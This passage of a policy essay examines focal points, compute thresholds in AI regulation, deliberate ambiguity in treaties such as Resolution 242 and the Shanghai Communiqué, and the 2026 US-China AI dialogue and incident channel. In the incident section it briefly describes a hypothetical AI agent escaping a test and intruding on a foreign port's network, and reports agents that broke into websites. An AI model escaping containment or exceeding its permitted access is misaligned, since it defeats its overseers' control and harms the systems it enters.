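| 10 and 1 | 66% and 52% | 36.9% | 35.0% |

The cue gave a significant improvement at 6:5 and 8:3, but not at 10:1. In a follow-up, *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (Isoni and Sugden, 2025), players again claimed near discs more often than far ones, though some whom the layout favoured did not take the advantage.

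A related experiment, described in the review by Isoni and colleagues, helps separate the effect of unequal payoffs from that of conflicting preferences. A couple can meet at either of two pizza places, and she will enjoy the evening more than he will at both. He may resent that, but he gains nothing by holding out for the other restaurant. Players matched more often in this game than when each wanted a different outcome, even with payoffs as unequal as 17 and 4. So parties can still settle on an obvious number when the deal benefits one much more than the other, but they are less likely to when each prefers a different number.

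Governments can talk, unlike most of these players, but Schelling expected focal points to matter even then. Negotiators with a deadline eventually reach a moment when nobody has time to reply, and they must then choose as if they couldn't talk. When experimenters gave players 90 seconds to see each other's claims and revise their own, the players first made sure that no money went to waste and then kept the shares as equal as they could. Nearness influenced who got the larger share only when several deals were equally good on both counts.

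A non-binding message from one party can make both much more likely to settle on the outcome that party prefers. In one game with prizes of 600 and 200 points, players settled on one player's preferred outcome 19% of the time. This rose to 96% when that player could send a non-binding message, and to 62% when she moved first, even though the other player could not see her move.

Two other results are relevant to committees and international talks. Groups of two chose the focal option more often than individuals did, especially when the gap between the two players' prizes was small. But in a game with one equal and two unequal outcomes, Indian players were more willing to follow a prompt towards an unequal outcome, while Americans responded more to a prompt towards the equal one. American and Indian negotiators may therefore differ on which option seems obvious.

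All of these experiments used modest sums and players who met once. They suggest that parties can agree on an obvious number when they hardly care which number they get. When they do care, they may use the obvious number only to settle what is left after bargaining.

### Power decides which outcome

In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that scholars of international cooperation had focused too much on how states avoid a mismatch and too little on which match they end up with. An outcome is Pareto-efficient when nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse, and the Pareto frontier is the set of all such outcomes. In the format game, both governments choosing A and both choosing B are on the frontier. Krasner argued that states in global communications fought over which point on this frontier to choose, and that the distribution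 of power decided the result.

He compared several kinds of communication. States disagreed about the basic principles of broadcasting across borders and of remote sensing, which is observing the earth from satellites. Some states were also far more powerful than others. A state with transmitters or satellites could go ahead without the others' agreement, and no common set of rules formed. No state could manage the radio spectrum alone, because two stations on one frequency interfere with each other, or telecommunications, because a call needs working equipment at both ends. States did make common rules in these two areas, and the rules changed when national power changed.

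According to Krasner, a strong state in a coordination game may use its power to decide who plays, set the rules (including who moves first), or change the payoffs by linking the issue to something else the weaker party wants. The message experiment suggests how much a party could gain from the right to speak first.

An obvious rule can favour the strong. States awarded rights to build satellite systems on a first-come, first-served basis, which sounds neutral and is easy to apply. The economist Harvey J. Levin described how developing countries resented this rule because they thought slots were running out before they could use them. They also feared that latecomers would have to pay to open up new bands at higher frequencies.

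Power explains less, and a focal point is most useful, when the parties are evenly matched or a strong state has no preference. Northland might be able to impose format A, but if it has no format yet, it may take whichever one its engineers already know.

### Counting the computation in an AI model

Compute thresholds are the best-known numbers in AI safety rules. The compute used to train a model is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are simple arithmetic steps. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), a critique of such thresholds, lists the same figure.

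| Measure | Threshold in FLOP | What happens above it | Main purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | Developers report to the federal government | National security and safe development | Ended January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Developers assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents | Control of "systemic risk" | In force |
| US Framework for AI Diffusion (2025) | 10^26 | Export controls on model weights | Keeping the lead of the US and its allies | Ended May 2025 |
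| California's frontier AI act (2025) | 10^26 | Developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Openness about catastrophic risks | In force since January 2026 |

The three American measures use the same number for quite different reasons. A federal official who wanted to know what rivals might steal, an export-control lawyer and a Californian legislator worried about mass casualties needed to agree only on the threshold at which their rules would apply.

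Compute suits such agreements because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and nobody has to define danger first. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend its limited use as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. They were answering the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who had questioned whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds could soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler thought she had paid too little attention to the thresholds' purpose.

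### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

President Biden's order of October 2023 used 10^26 as its threshold until the Commerce Department could write a better definition. The order gave no derivation for this number, and *Data-Centric AI Governance* calls it arbitrary. The same paper lists an estimate of 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, so the American threshold was more than four times as high. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a threshold above the frontier as a way to catch new capabilities that are hard to predict. An official who mainly wanted early notice of the next generation of models could defend 10^26 on those grounds.

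The European number came out of a harder negotiation. In November 2023, Germany and France, with Italy's support, resisted strict rules for powerful general-purpose models to spare their own AI companies (Kohn and van Neerven, *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk*, 2023). The European Commission then offered a compromise that kept stricter duties for stronger models but weakened regulation overall, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). The talks ended on 8 December with a deal that drew on proposals from the Commission, the Spanish presidency, Parliament and the Council (Kutterer, *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*).

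The next day the legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2023) complained that the 10^25 threshold was too high. As far as he knew, only GPT-4, potentially Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it. Both models he named were American, so the threshold may have had little effect at first on the objecting governments' own companies. That could have made it easier for those governments to accept, although nobody has shown that this was decisive.

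European negotiators chose a threshold of 10^25, although the American figure of 10^26 had been available for five weeks. This suggests that parties don't simply copy the most prominent figure. A threshold of 10^26 would probably have covered no model then on the market. The European Commission explains that the initial threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, and that training a model of that size cost tens of millions of euros. *Data-Centric AI Governance* puts Claude 2, a rival to GPT-4, at 3.9 × 10^24. Any threshold between that and GPT-4's 2.2 × 10^25 would have separated the two models, and 10^25 is the only power of ten in that range. The negotiators seem to have narrowed the range to suit the threshold's purpose, then followed the habit of using round numbers to choose a figure within it.

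Using a number of operations also let delegations settle on a rule when they could not have agreed on a list of dangers. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that "systemic risk" in the AI Act works less as a concrete threshold than as a stand-in for uncertainty about what these models might do.

### Why the numbers spread

In January 2025 President Trump revoked the federal order that had introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations, but US states kept using it. New York's legislature passed a bill with the same figure in June, and in September California's governor signed an act that also uses it and is now in force. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had combined the figure with a training cost of more than $100 million.

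This sequence fits McAdams and Nadler's argument in *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* that a stated rule can guide people who want to coordinate, even if no sanctions back it and nobody thinks it legitimate. Drivers in a new country would follow a sign telling them which side of the road to use because they would expect others to follow it. By 2025 no federal law backed the American number, but developers had already worked out which of their models it covered, and a legislator who reused it did not have to defend a new one. The repetition looks like copying, though a small circle of researchers advising several governments could have produced much the same result.

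Where no law sets a precedent, proposals vary much more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which give thresholds. All four use whole powers of ten, measured in FLOP, but their limits for banning a training run range from 10^24 to 10^27, a thousandfold difference. Licensing or monitoring begins at 10^25 in two of them and at 10^22 in another.

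*Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, is one of the proposals that start at 10^25 FLOP. It would require a register of all American training runs above that level and ban those above 10^27. It presents the register as a slightly stronger version of the reporting that Biden's order had required, but uses the same threshold as the EU.

### Two thresholds at once

The European and American numbers have coexisted since 2023. A model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. This is a manageable nuisance for its developer, which counts the operations once, compares the total with both numbers and meets the European duties. The common unit serves the same purpose as the conversion program in the format example. Because the mismatch causes so little trouble, neither side has much reason to give up its own figure.

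Krasner's comparison supports the same conclusion. The EU and American governments are more like the states with broadcasting transmitters than the states sharing the spectrum. The EU can set conditions for anyone who sells in its market, and American governments can regulate the developers on their territory. Neither needs the other's consent, and each side's rule still works if the other classifies a model differently, whereas two stations on the same frequency would interfere with each other.

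A treaty that banned training above a certain size, by contrast, would require the parties to use the same number. If one country stopped at 10^25 and another at 10^27, the first would give up larger training runs and still face the danger from the second's. The parties would also care a great deal about which number they chose, and in laboratory experiments focal points worked worst under those conditions. They would also need to trust each other's counting, since a country that secretly went over the limit could gain an advantage.

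### When a number outlives its reason

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) reports estimates from April 2025 of about 30 publicly available models above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and two above the American threshold of 10^26. About sixteen months earlier, the European threshold had covered perhaps four models. The American threshold had only just begun to cover any by April 2025. The paper extrapolates to a median of 165 models above the European threshold by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval from 103 to 306, and a median of 81 above the American one.

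Compute has also become a worse guide to what a model can do. Better data, better algorithms and new designs let developers get the same capability from fewer operations. Some researchers adjust for this with a measure called effective compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the operations needed for a given capability halve every year. A developer who needed 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023 could train an equally capable model in 2026 with about 2.8 × 10^24, well below the European threshold. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation. The small model's own training may use little computation, so the total depends on whether the regulator adds in the large model's share, as Aguirre's proposal does.

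Outsiders cannot easily check the companies' totals. *Data-Centric AI Governance* notes that most well-known commercial developers do not publish them. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), existing rules provide no independent technical way to confirm that a reported figure is accurate or that a company has disclosed every relevant training run.

EU lawmakers foresaw some of this. The threshold creates only a presumption, and the Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk on other evidence of its capabilities or impact. Under Article 51(3) of the Act, the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, since a dangerous model may need less computation, but as computation gets cheaper,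 more developers will cross the threshold with models that are no longer exceptional, which is a reason to raise it.

The choice depends on what the threshold is for, a question everyone could avoid in 2023 by agreeing on the number. Those who want to single out the most advanced models should prefer 10^26, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to adopt that figure and review it regularly. People who want to catch dangerous capabilities have little reason to agree, since a model that could do harm in 2023 can still do it when thirty others are available. Even 10^25 may be too high for that purpose.

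In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to one. He described a tension between adapting the rules and keeping the law predictable for companies that had planned around the existing number. In May, the Commission's page on *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* described the threshold as "currently under review". The EU amended the Act that summer, but the 27 July text on the Commission's *Article 51* page still gives the threshold as 10^25.

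A year earlier, the Commission had raised a different threshold, the amount of computation its guidelines use to decide what counts as a general-purpose model. The threshold was 10^22 FLOP in the draft and 10^23 in the final version, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The tenfold change was still fairly easy because the number was only a draft and companies had not yet built their compliance plans around it.

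## Wording that each side can read in its own way

A threshold of 10^25 operations leaves little to interpret, so a government that dislikes it has to object or give in. When a rule is expressed in words, negotiators can look for a phrase that each side reads differently, so that both can accept the text without giving up their positions. Diplomats call this deliberate ambiguity, and those who approve of it call it constructive ambiguity.

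With deliberate ambiguity, each side already has its own reading of the text, knows that the other side reads it differently, and accepts it anyway. This differs slightly from Sunstein's agreement on abstractions, where legislators who write "reasonable" may not yet know what the word will require.

### How drafters leave a text open

The simplest method is to leave a key term undefined. A 1944 treaty requires Mexico to deliver a set amount of water from tributaries of the Rio Grande to the United States over each five-year period, but allows it to make up a shortfall in the next period if there has been an "extraordinary drought". The treaty doesn't define that term, so the two countries can agree on the rainfall figures and still disagree about whether Mexico is in breach. The EU AI Act similarly requires the risks that remain in a high-risk system to be "acceptable" without defining the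 word.

Drafters can also qualify a duty with a phrase such as "as appropriate" or "where feasible", which usually lets the party that owes the duty decide, at least at first, when it applies. For example, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 commits its members to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date". States without nuclear weapons have complained for decades that the date has passed.

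An agreement written in two languages can mean different things in each, sometimes by accident. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters presume that the official versions mean the same thing. If a difference remains, they choose the meaning that best reconciles the versions in light of the treaty's object and purpose. This rule doesn't help much when the parties settled for a shared text because they couldn't agree on its purpose.

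Negotiators may also leave a question out of an agreement. They can set up a hotline, for instance, without requiring anyone to answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China declined the call, although the two ministries had shared a telephone link for years.

In a parallel statement, each party sets out its position in its own name, and neither endorses the other's. This is the most honest of these methods because readers can see the disagreement.

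### Resolution 242

After the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 242. Its English text calls for Israeli forces to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The French text has "des territoires occupés". "Des" combines "from" and "the", so a French reader will naturally take the phrase to mean all the territories Israel had captured. Israel read the English phrase, which has no "the", as requiring withdrawal from only some of the territories.

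The missing English word was deliberate. Lord Caradon, the British ambassador who sponsored the text, resisted attempts to add "the" or "all". Before the vote, India's delegate explained that his government understood the resolution to require total withdrawal. Caradon answered that each delegation spoke only for itself and that only the resolution would bind them. The members therefore knew about the disagreement when they voted. The French wording seems instead to be a by-product of translation, since the British drafted in English and French usually needs an article where English does not.

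Both sides could also cite other parts of the resolution. The preamble rejects the acquisition of territory by war, which favours the Arab reading. The resolution also affirms every state's right to live within "secure and recognized boundaries", which suggests that the old lines might change.

The resolution gave a UN envoy a mandate and gave later negotiators a common starting point. Egypt and Israel named it as the basis for a settlement in the Camp David accords of 1978, and by 1982 Israel had withdrawn from almost all of Sinai. They settled that withdrawal in a new treaty with a map and a timetable, without deciding what the English phrase meant. Almost sixty years after the resolution, the parties still disagree about what the phrase requires on the West Bank, and Israel has held the land in the meantime.

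### The Shanghai Communiqué

When President Nixon visited China in February 1972, the United States did not yet have diplomatic relations with the government in Beijing. The communiqué issued at the end of the visit sets out many of the two sides' views separately. On Taiwan, the United States "acknowledges" that all Chinese on either side of the Taiwan Strait maintain that there is one China and that Taiwan is part of it, and says it does not challenge that position. Acknowledging a view does not mean sharing it, but Beijing could still point to an American sentence about one China.

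In the communiqué, the United States also promised to gradually reduce its forces on Taiwan "as the tension in the area diminishes". The qualifier mattered a good deal because it left Washington to judge how tense the area was and gave China a reason to help reduce the tension.

In 1972 the Chinese text used *renshi dao*, which means roughly "is aware". The communiqué issued when the two countries established relations in 1979 used *chengren*, which is closer to "recognises", but the English version kept "acknowledges". When a senator asked about the change, Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, replied that the United States regarded the English text as binding.

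The wording has lasted for more than fifty years, partly because it concerns what the United States thinks about Taiwan's status more than what it must do day to day. The two governments have been able to trade, exchange ambassadors and hold summits without settling their disagreement about the verb.

### The American and Chinese texts of September 2026

The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI on 14 May 2024. Each side published its own account, but Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* found no major agreement in either. That November, the White House reported that President Biden and Xi Jinping had affirmed the need for humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026, after President Trump visited Beijing, China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their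 governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own text a day later. A ChinaTechNews article, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), quotes the AI passages of both, which match almost clause for clause.

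| Clause | White House | Chinese State Council | Does the wording affect what anyone does? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | No, as long as "SI" covers whatever "AI" covers |
| Status of the talks | The countries "established" them | The countries agreed on their "establishment" | Hardly |
| Subject | Views on the risks and benefits of SI | Views on the risks and benefits of AI | Somewhat, since each side can choose which risks to raise |
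| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" | Only if one side insisted on meeting before 1 November |
| Incidents | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral channel for "AI incidents" | Yes, because neither side defined an incident |

An ambiguity matters if two officials, each following their own government's text, would act differently because of it. The difference in names attracted the most attention but matters least by this test. In American usage, "super intelligence" (SI) so far means the same as "AI", so an American and a Chinese official would be talking about the same machines. This would change if Washington later reserved "SI" for the most advanced systems. A fairly simple program that sent two trains down the same track could then cause an AI incident that did not count as an SI incident.

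Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new term. The White House went further, reporting that both sides had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry responded that it attached importance to the American position and "respects the US side's wording". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* notes that China neither confirmed nor denied Trump's account. "Respects" works much as "acknowledges" did in 1972. Beijing avoided contradicting Trump and continued to write "AI".

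The two sides also count the meetings differently, though the difference matters little. The Chinese commerce ministry considers a session held during trade talks between 20 and 23 September to be the first, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The American administration describes the November talks as the first, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

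The commerce ministry also places the AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, led by Vice Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The two men know each other and can reach their leaders. But they also negotiate tariffs, so either side could be tempted to trade a concession on AI safety for one on something else.

### What counts as an incident

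Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. The State Council's clause does not define one either. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what kinds of notification the two sides would give each other.

Small differences in how people describe the channel already suggest different scopes. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses "AI-related incidents", which is arguably broader than the State Council's "AI incidents". If trading programs worsened a stock market crash without malfunctioning, the crash might be AI-related without being an AI incident. A Chinese-language newspaper report, Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路？*, uses *tufa shijian*, a term that Chinese law uses for emergencies.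 A theft of model weights over several months might not qualify. Stan reports that American officials had proposed alerts before the summit for AI incidents that count as threats to national security, which would be a narrower scope still.

An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the text would cover "a stolen model", a market crash or an intrusion that used AI, and who would be at each end of the line. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the same article, worried that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country, it was unclear how one government would assure the other that it was not under deliberate attack. His worry was plausible, since OpenAI had already acknowledged that its agents had broken into websites, including an Australian government data portal.

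Suppose an American company's agent escapes from a test and spends a night inside a Chinese port's network without disrupting the port's work. The company's engineers notice in the morning and shut it down. Officials in Washington find no damage and decide that this was an embarrassing fault at a private company, not a threat to national security, so they don't call Beijing. Meanwhile, the port's security staff find an intruder with an American address. Officials in Beijing think the channel was meant for exactly this kind of incident, and Washington's silence makes them more suspicious. Both governments can believe that they kept the agreement.

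The two governments have reasons not to write a definition. A list of incidents would show each side what the other fears most. A duty to report stolen models would be awkward if the government receiving the report might be the thief. And a definition written in 2026 could be out of date within a year, as the history of compute thresholds suggests. But the two sides could still settle who answers, how soon they must reply, and whether a government admits fault by reporting an incident, without deciding what the channel is ultimately for.

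### "Respect" and global governance

In May, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) described a relationship based on "fairness and reciprocity". The American fact sheet in September added "respect", which looks like a courtesy, so that the phrase became "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

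China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, quickly explained what he took the extra word, "respect", to mean. According to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), it covers sovereignty and territorial integrity, each country's choice of social system, and the other side's "core interests and major concerns". Taiwan would be an obvious example. An American official might have taken the word to mean courtesy.

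This ambiguity could affect the AI talks. Two days after the State Council's text, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun presented the AI dialogue as part of building a relationship based on respect, fairness and reciprocity. If Washington sold weapons to Taiwan, Beijing could say that the United States had broken the terms on which the dialogue was based. China also suspended talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024 because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

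The governments also gave different accounts of what the dialogue should lead to. Guo called it an "important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone, and repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, as writing that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A reporter asked Guo whether the arrangement was closer to the American approach, which focuses on safety and on alerts between particular parties, than to the broad multilateral one that China had favoured. Zaobao reports no direct answer, only that he restated China's support for the UN and its willingness to talk to Washington.

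Both governments can send officials to the same talks despite this difference. It will start to matter if the talks produce something worth copying, such as a test for dangerous models. Beijing would then have a reason to take it to the UN, and Washington a reason to block the move.

### From Bessent's speech to Shenzhen

Over the next two months, officials on both sides described the agreement in stronger terms than the September texts. On 23 October, Wang said that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). On the American side, Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according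 to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Bessent also described the channel as a way of alerting each other to "serious incidents". The September texts did not mention alerts or use the word "serious". Calling it a channel for alerts, rather than just for communication, suggests that one side ought to contact the other when an incident happens. "Serious" narrows the incidents that would require this, though the word is as open to interpretation here as in the invented 72-hour rule. Both additions were one side's interpretation, and China had not published anything that committed it to them.

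Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit. The headline of Euronews' report that day, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), sums up the two positions fairly well. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the countries should strengthen coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua attributes this call to Xi, whereas it uses the phrase "the two sides agreed" for an action plan for the relationship. The account does not mention military AI.

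Bessent gave a different account on American television the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later gave a third version, that no major military operation should start without human involvement.

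These versions would affect the armed forces differently. A warship's defence system, for example, might fire at incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react. If humans must take part in *any* military decision, the navy may have to change how it uses the system. If the rule covers only major actions, shooting down one missile is probably exempt. If it covers only the launch of an operation, a commander could approve an attack on Monday and let software choose the targets until Friday. The word "involved" is just as open to interpretation, since an officer who approves 300 suggested targets in ten minutes is involved in some sense.

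The Chinese wording is ambiguous in a different way. "Under human control" applies to AI in general, so it could cover weapons, chatbots and factory robots. But a government can claim to control a weapon because humans designed it, set its limits and can switch it off, even if no one approves each shot. The two accounts therefore differ in substance as well as emphasis, since Bessent reported an agreement about military decisions and Xinhua reported Xi's wish about AI as a whole.

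The leaders could agree on shared wording when they wanted to. *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (News, 2026) reports that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration after their meeting in Shenzhen that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Presidents Reagan and Gorbachev had used almost the same words in 1985, so the leaders did not have to negotiate the wording from scratch. For military AI, the public had Bessent's recollection in an interview and a Chinese account that did not mention the subject. The leaders may have agreed in private, and Beijing may have preferred not to publish the agreement.

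At a press conference on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of what they would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. "Guardrails" is even less specific than "incident". The announcement marks a change of attitude, because Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails in September. Four days before the press conference, his administration had tightened the limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. Bessent saw no conflict between the two policies, but Chinese officials who had just heard a promise of respect may have.

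### What open wording does to later conduct

It is hard to measure whether vague wording weakens an agreement, because negotiators tend to use it for the duties that governments like least. If governments neglect those duties, the wording may be the cause, or they might have neglected them under precise wording too.

Katerina Linos and Tom Pegram avoided this problem in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (2016) by studying the Paris Principles, a set of non-binding standards from 1991 for national human rights institutions, public bodies that monitor how a state treats people. Representatives of such institutions wrote the principles at a workshop, and governments had almost no chance to weaken the parts they disliked. Whether a provision was worded firmly or flexibly therefore did not simply depend on how easy governments found it. For example, the principles require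 an institution to have a broad mandate laid down in law, but state only that it "may be authorized" to hear complaints from individuals.

Linos and Pegram used case studies and data on 22 safeguards in 107 institutions, and found that wording had large effects even though the whole document was non-binding. Both democracies and authoritarian states closely followed the firm terms, but authoritarian states either ignored the flexibly worded tasks or put less effort into them than before. In their data, asking for something in flexible language had about the same effect as leaving it out.

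This is probably the best evidence on the question, and it counts against the common belief that a weak clause is at least a start. But an international association grades its member institutions against the Paris Principles, so a government that ignored a firm term risked a poor grade. The US-China texts have no similar review. The study also deals mainly with options and caveats, not with phrases that two rivals read in opposite ways. If its results do apply to the US-China texts, both governments will probably set up the incident channel, which they firmly committed to, and do little about the questions they left open.

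The 1994 peace treaty between Israel and Jordan committed the two countries to cooperate in finding an additional 50 million cubic metres of drinkable water a year for Jordan. It did not settle where the water would come from, who would pay for it, or how the countries would share the loss in a drought. Itay Fischhendler, whose work on water treaties includes *When Ambiguity in Treaty Design Becomes Destructive* (2008), argues that ambiguity helped the leaders conclude the treaty and defend it at home, since each could describe the water clauses in the way his own public preferred.

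A severe drought came within five years, and in 1999 Israel told Jordan that it could not deliver the expected amount of water. Jordan replied that the treaty contained no exception for dry years. Because the treaty had no rule for drought, each side could defend its position, and the quarrel became a diplomatic crisis before they settled it by negotiation. The treaty survived, and the joint water committee it had created gave officials a place to discuss the dispute. This case study of one treaty cannot show how often ambiguity turns out badly. It does show that, because farmers needed the water that summer, the lack of a drought rule was more dangerous than an unclear statement of principle would have been.

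Resolution 1441 on Iraq, which the Security Council adopted unanimously in November 2002, is the best-known case of ambiguity over the use of force. It gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm and warned of "serious consequences". If Iraq failed to cooperate, inspectors would report to the Council, which would meet to "consider" the situation. The resolution left open whether the Council then had to decide on war or only discuss the situation before its members acted. On the day of the vote, France, Russia and China declared that the text excluded any automatic use of force. The American ambassador also said that the resolution did not make the use of force automatic, but he added that nothing in it prevented a state from enforcing earlier resolutions if the Council failed to act.

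Michael Byers, a scholar of international law, argues in *Agreeing to Disagree* (2004) that this ambiguity was intentional and had some benefit. The United States and Britain could defend the invasion of March 2003 as enforcement of existing resolutions, while their opponents could call it a breach of the same resolutions, so nobody had to rewrite the general law on the use of force to suit the strongest state. This is a reasonable argument about protecting the legal system, but it offers little to anyone who wanted the resolution to settle whether there would be a war.

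Even the lawyers on one side found the text hard to interpret. In confidential advice on 7 March 2003, Britain's attorney general wrote that the wording left the legal position unclear and that a further resolution would be the safest course. Ten days later he said publicly that the war would be lawful without one.

### Buying time at the price of a later quarrel

The argument for ambiguity is strongest when waiting is likely to help. Resolution 1441 brought weapons inspectors back to Iraq and delayed a war by a few months. Resolution 242 kept a common text available until Egypt and Israel were ready to make peace. The United States and China now have named officials who are supposed to talk about AI, and probably would not yet if they had insisted on defining an incident first. The Straits Times quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution before the Shenzhen meeting as saying that anything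 like an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If he was right, insisting on more precise wording in September would realistically have produced no text at all.

A side that relied on its own reading feels cheated when the other acts on a different one. This can leave the parties trusting each other less than if they had never agreed. After the invasion of Iraq, France could complain that its vote had helped to justify a war it opposed. The Americans could answer that France had agreed to "serious consequences" and then refused to back any. The text the Council had voted for gave both complaints some support.

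Unclear wording can be harmless or dangerous depending on what it covers. Governments can live for decades with the unclear verb about Taiwan's status in the Shanghai Communiqué because they rarely have to act on it. They cannot do this with an incident that unfolds overnight, such as an AI agent inside another country's network. Like the drought in Jordan, it requires somebody to act before the diplomats can meet. If the two governments want to keep some of their wording open, it is better to do so when describing the purpose of the dialogue than when setting the conditions for making a call.

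### Who decides what the words mean

Drafters of ambiguous texts sometimes expect a court to settle the meaning later. This works where courts have jurisdiction over the parties, but the International Court of Justice can usually rule on a dispute between states only if both have consented. In September, the United States and China published announcements rather than a treaty.

The side that can act without the other's help tends to put its own reading into effect first. Israel held the land that Resolution 242 was about, and it could control the water that Jordan was waiting for. The United States and Britain had troops on Iraq's border. In each case the other side kept its reading but had to accept what had already happened, unless it could impose consequences on the stronger party. Jordan got a negotiated outcome because Israel valued the peace treaty.

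With the incident channel, the government that learns of an incident first gets to interpret the wording, and this will often be the government whose company caused the incident. If Washington thinks an escaped agent is not worth a call, Beijing will not know there was anything to interpret. The receiving government also has some influence. If it punishes candour by publishing the report or demanding compensation, it will receive fewer reports.

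The first few calls will probably matter more than any later speech about the channel. If one government reports an escaped agent and the other answers calmly, officials on both sides will have a precedent to follow, even if they never define "incident". An unanswered call would also set a precedent. Bessent and He might not be the ones dealing with it, since each will eventually hand the job to someone who was not there in September.

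## How standards bodies decide that they have consensus

The American and Chinese governments could each publish their own account of what they had agreed about AI, but a standards committee has to publish one text for everyone who will use it. Its members need a way to tell when they have agreed, so they look for objections. Under the ISO and IEC definition of consensus, sustained opposition on a substantial issue prevents consensus only if it comes from "any important part of the concerned interests". Members must also try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments, but they don't have to be unanimous.

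This definition leaves much to the judgment of the committee's leaders. Suppose one expert insists for three meetings that a draft on AI incidents should cover near misses. The leaders first judge whether an important part of the concerned interests shares the objection. If not, they record it and move on. If so, they have to try in good faith to resolve it, but they don't have to succeed, because sustained opposition is not a veto. They never have to ask the members who support the draft why they support it.

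### From proposal to publication

The *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) set out the procedure. The new edition, which took effect on 5 October 2026, is the first single set of procedures for both organisations. An AI company cannot propose an international standard by itself. It has to persuade a national standards body, a committee or its secretariat, or an outside organisation with the closest kind of liaison status to do so. The proposer must justify the new work, and an annex to the Directives explains how. The proposer's reasons therefore enter the record at the start, but countries can vote for the proposal without sharing them.

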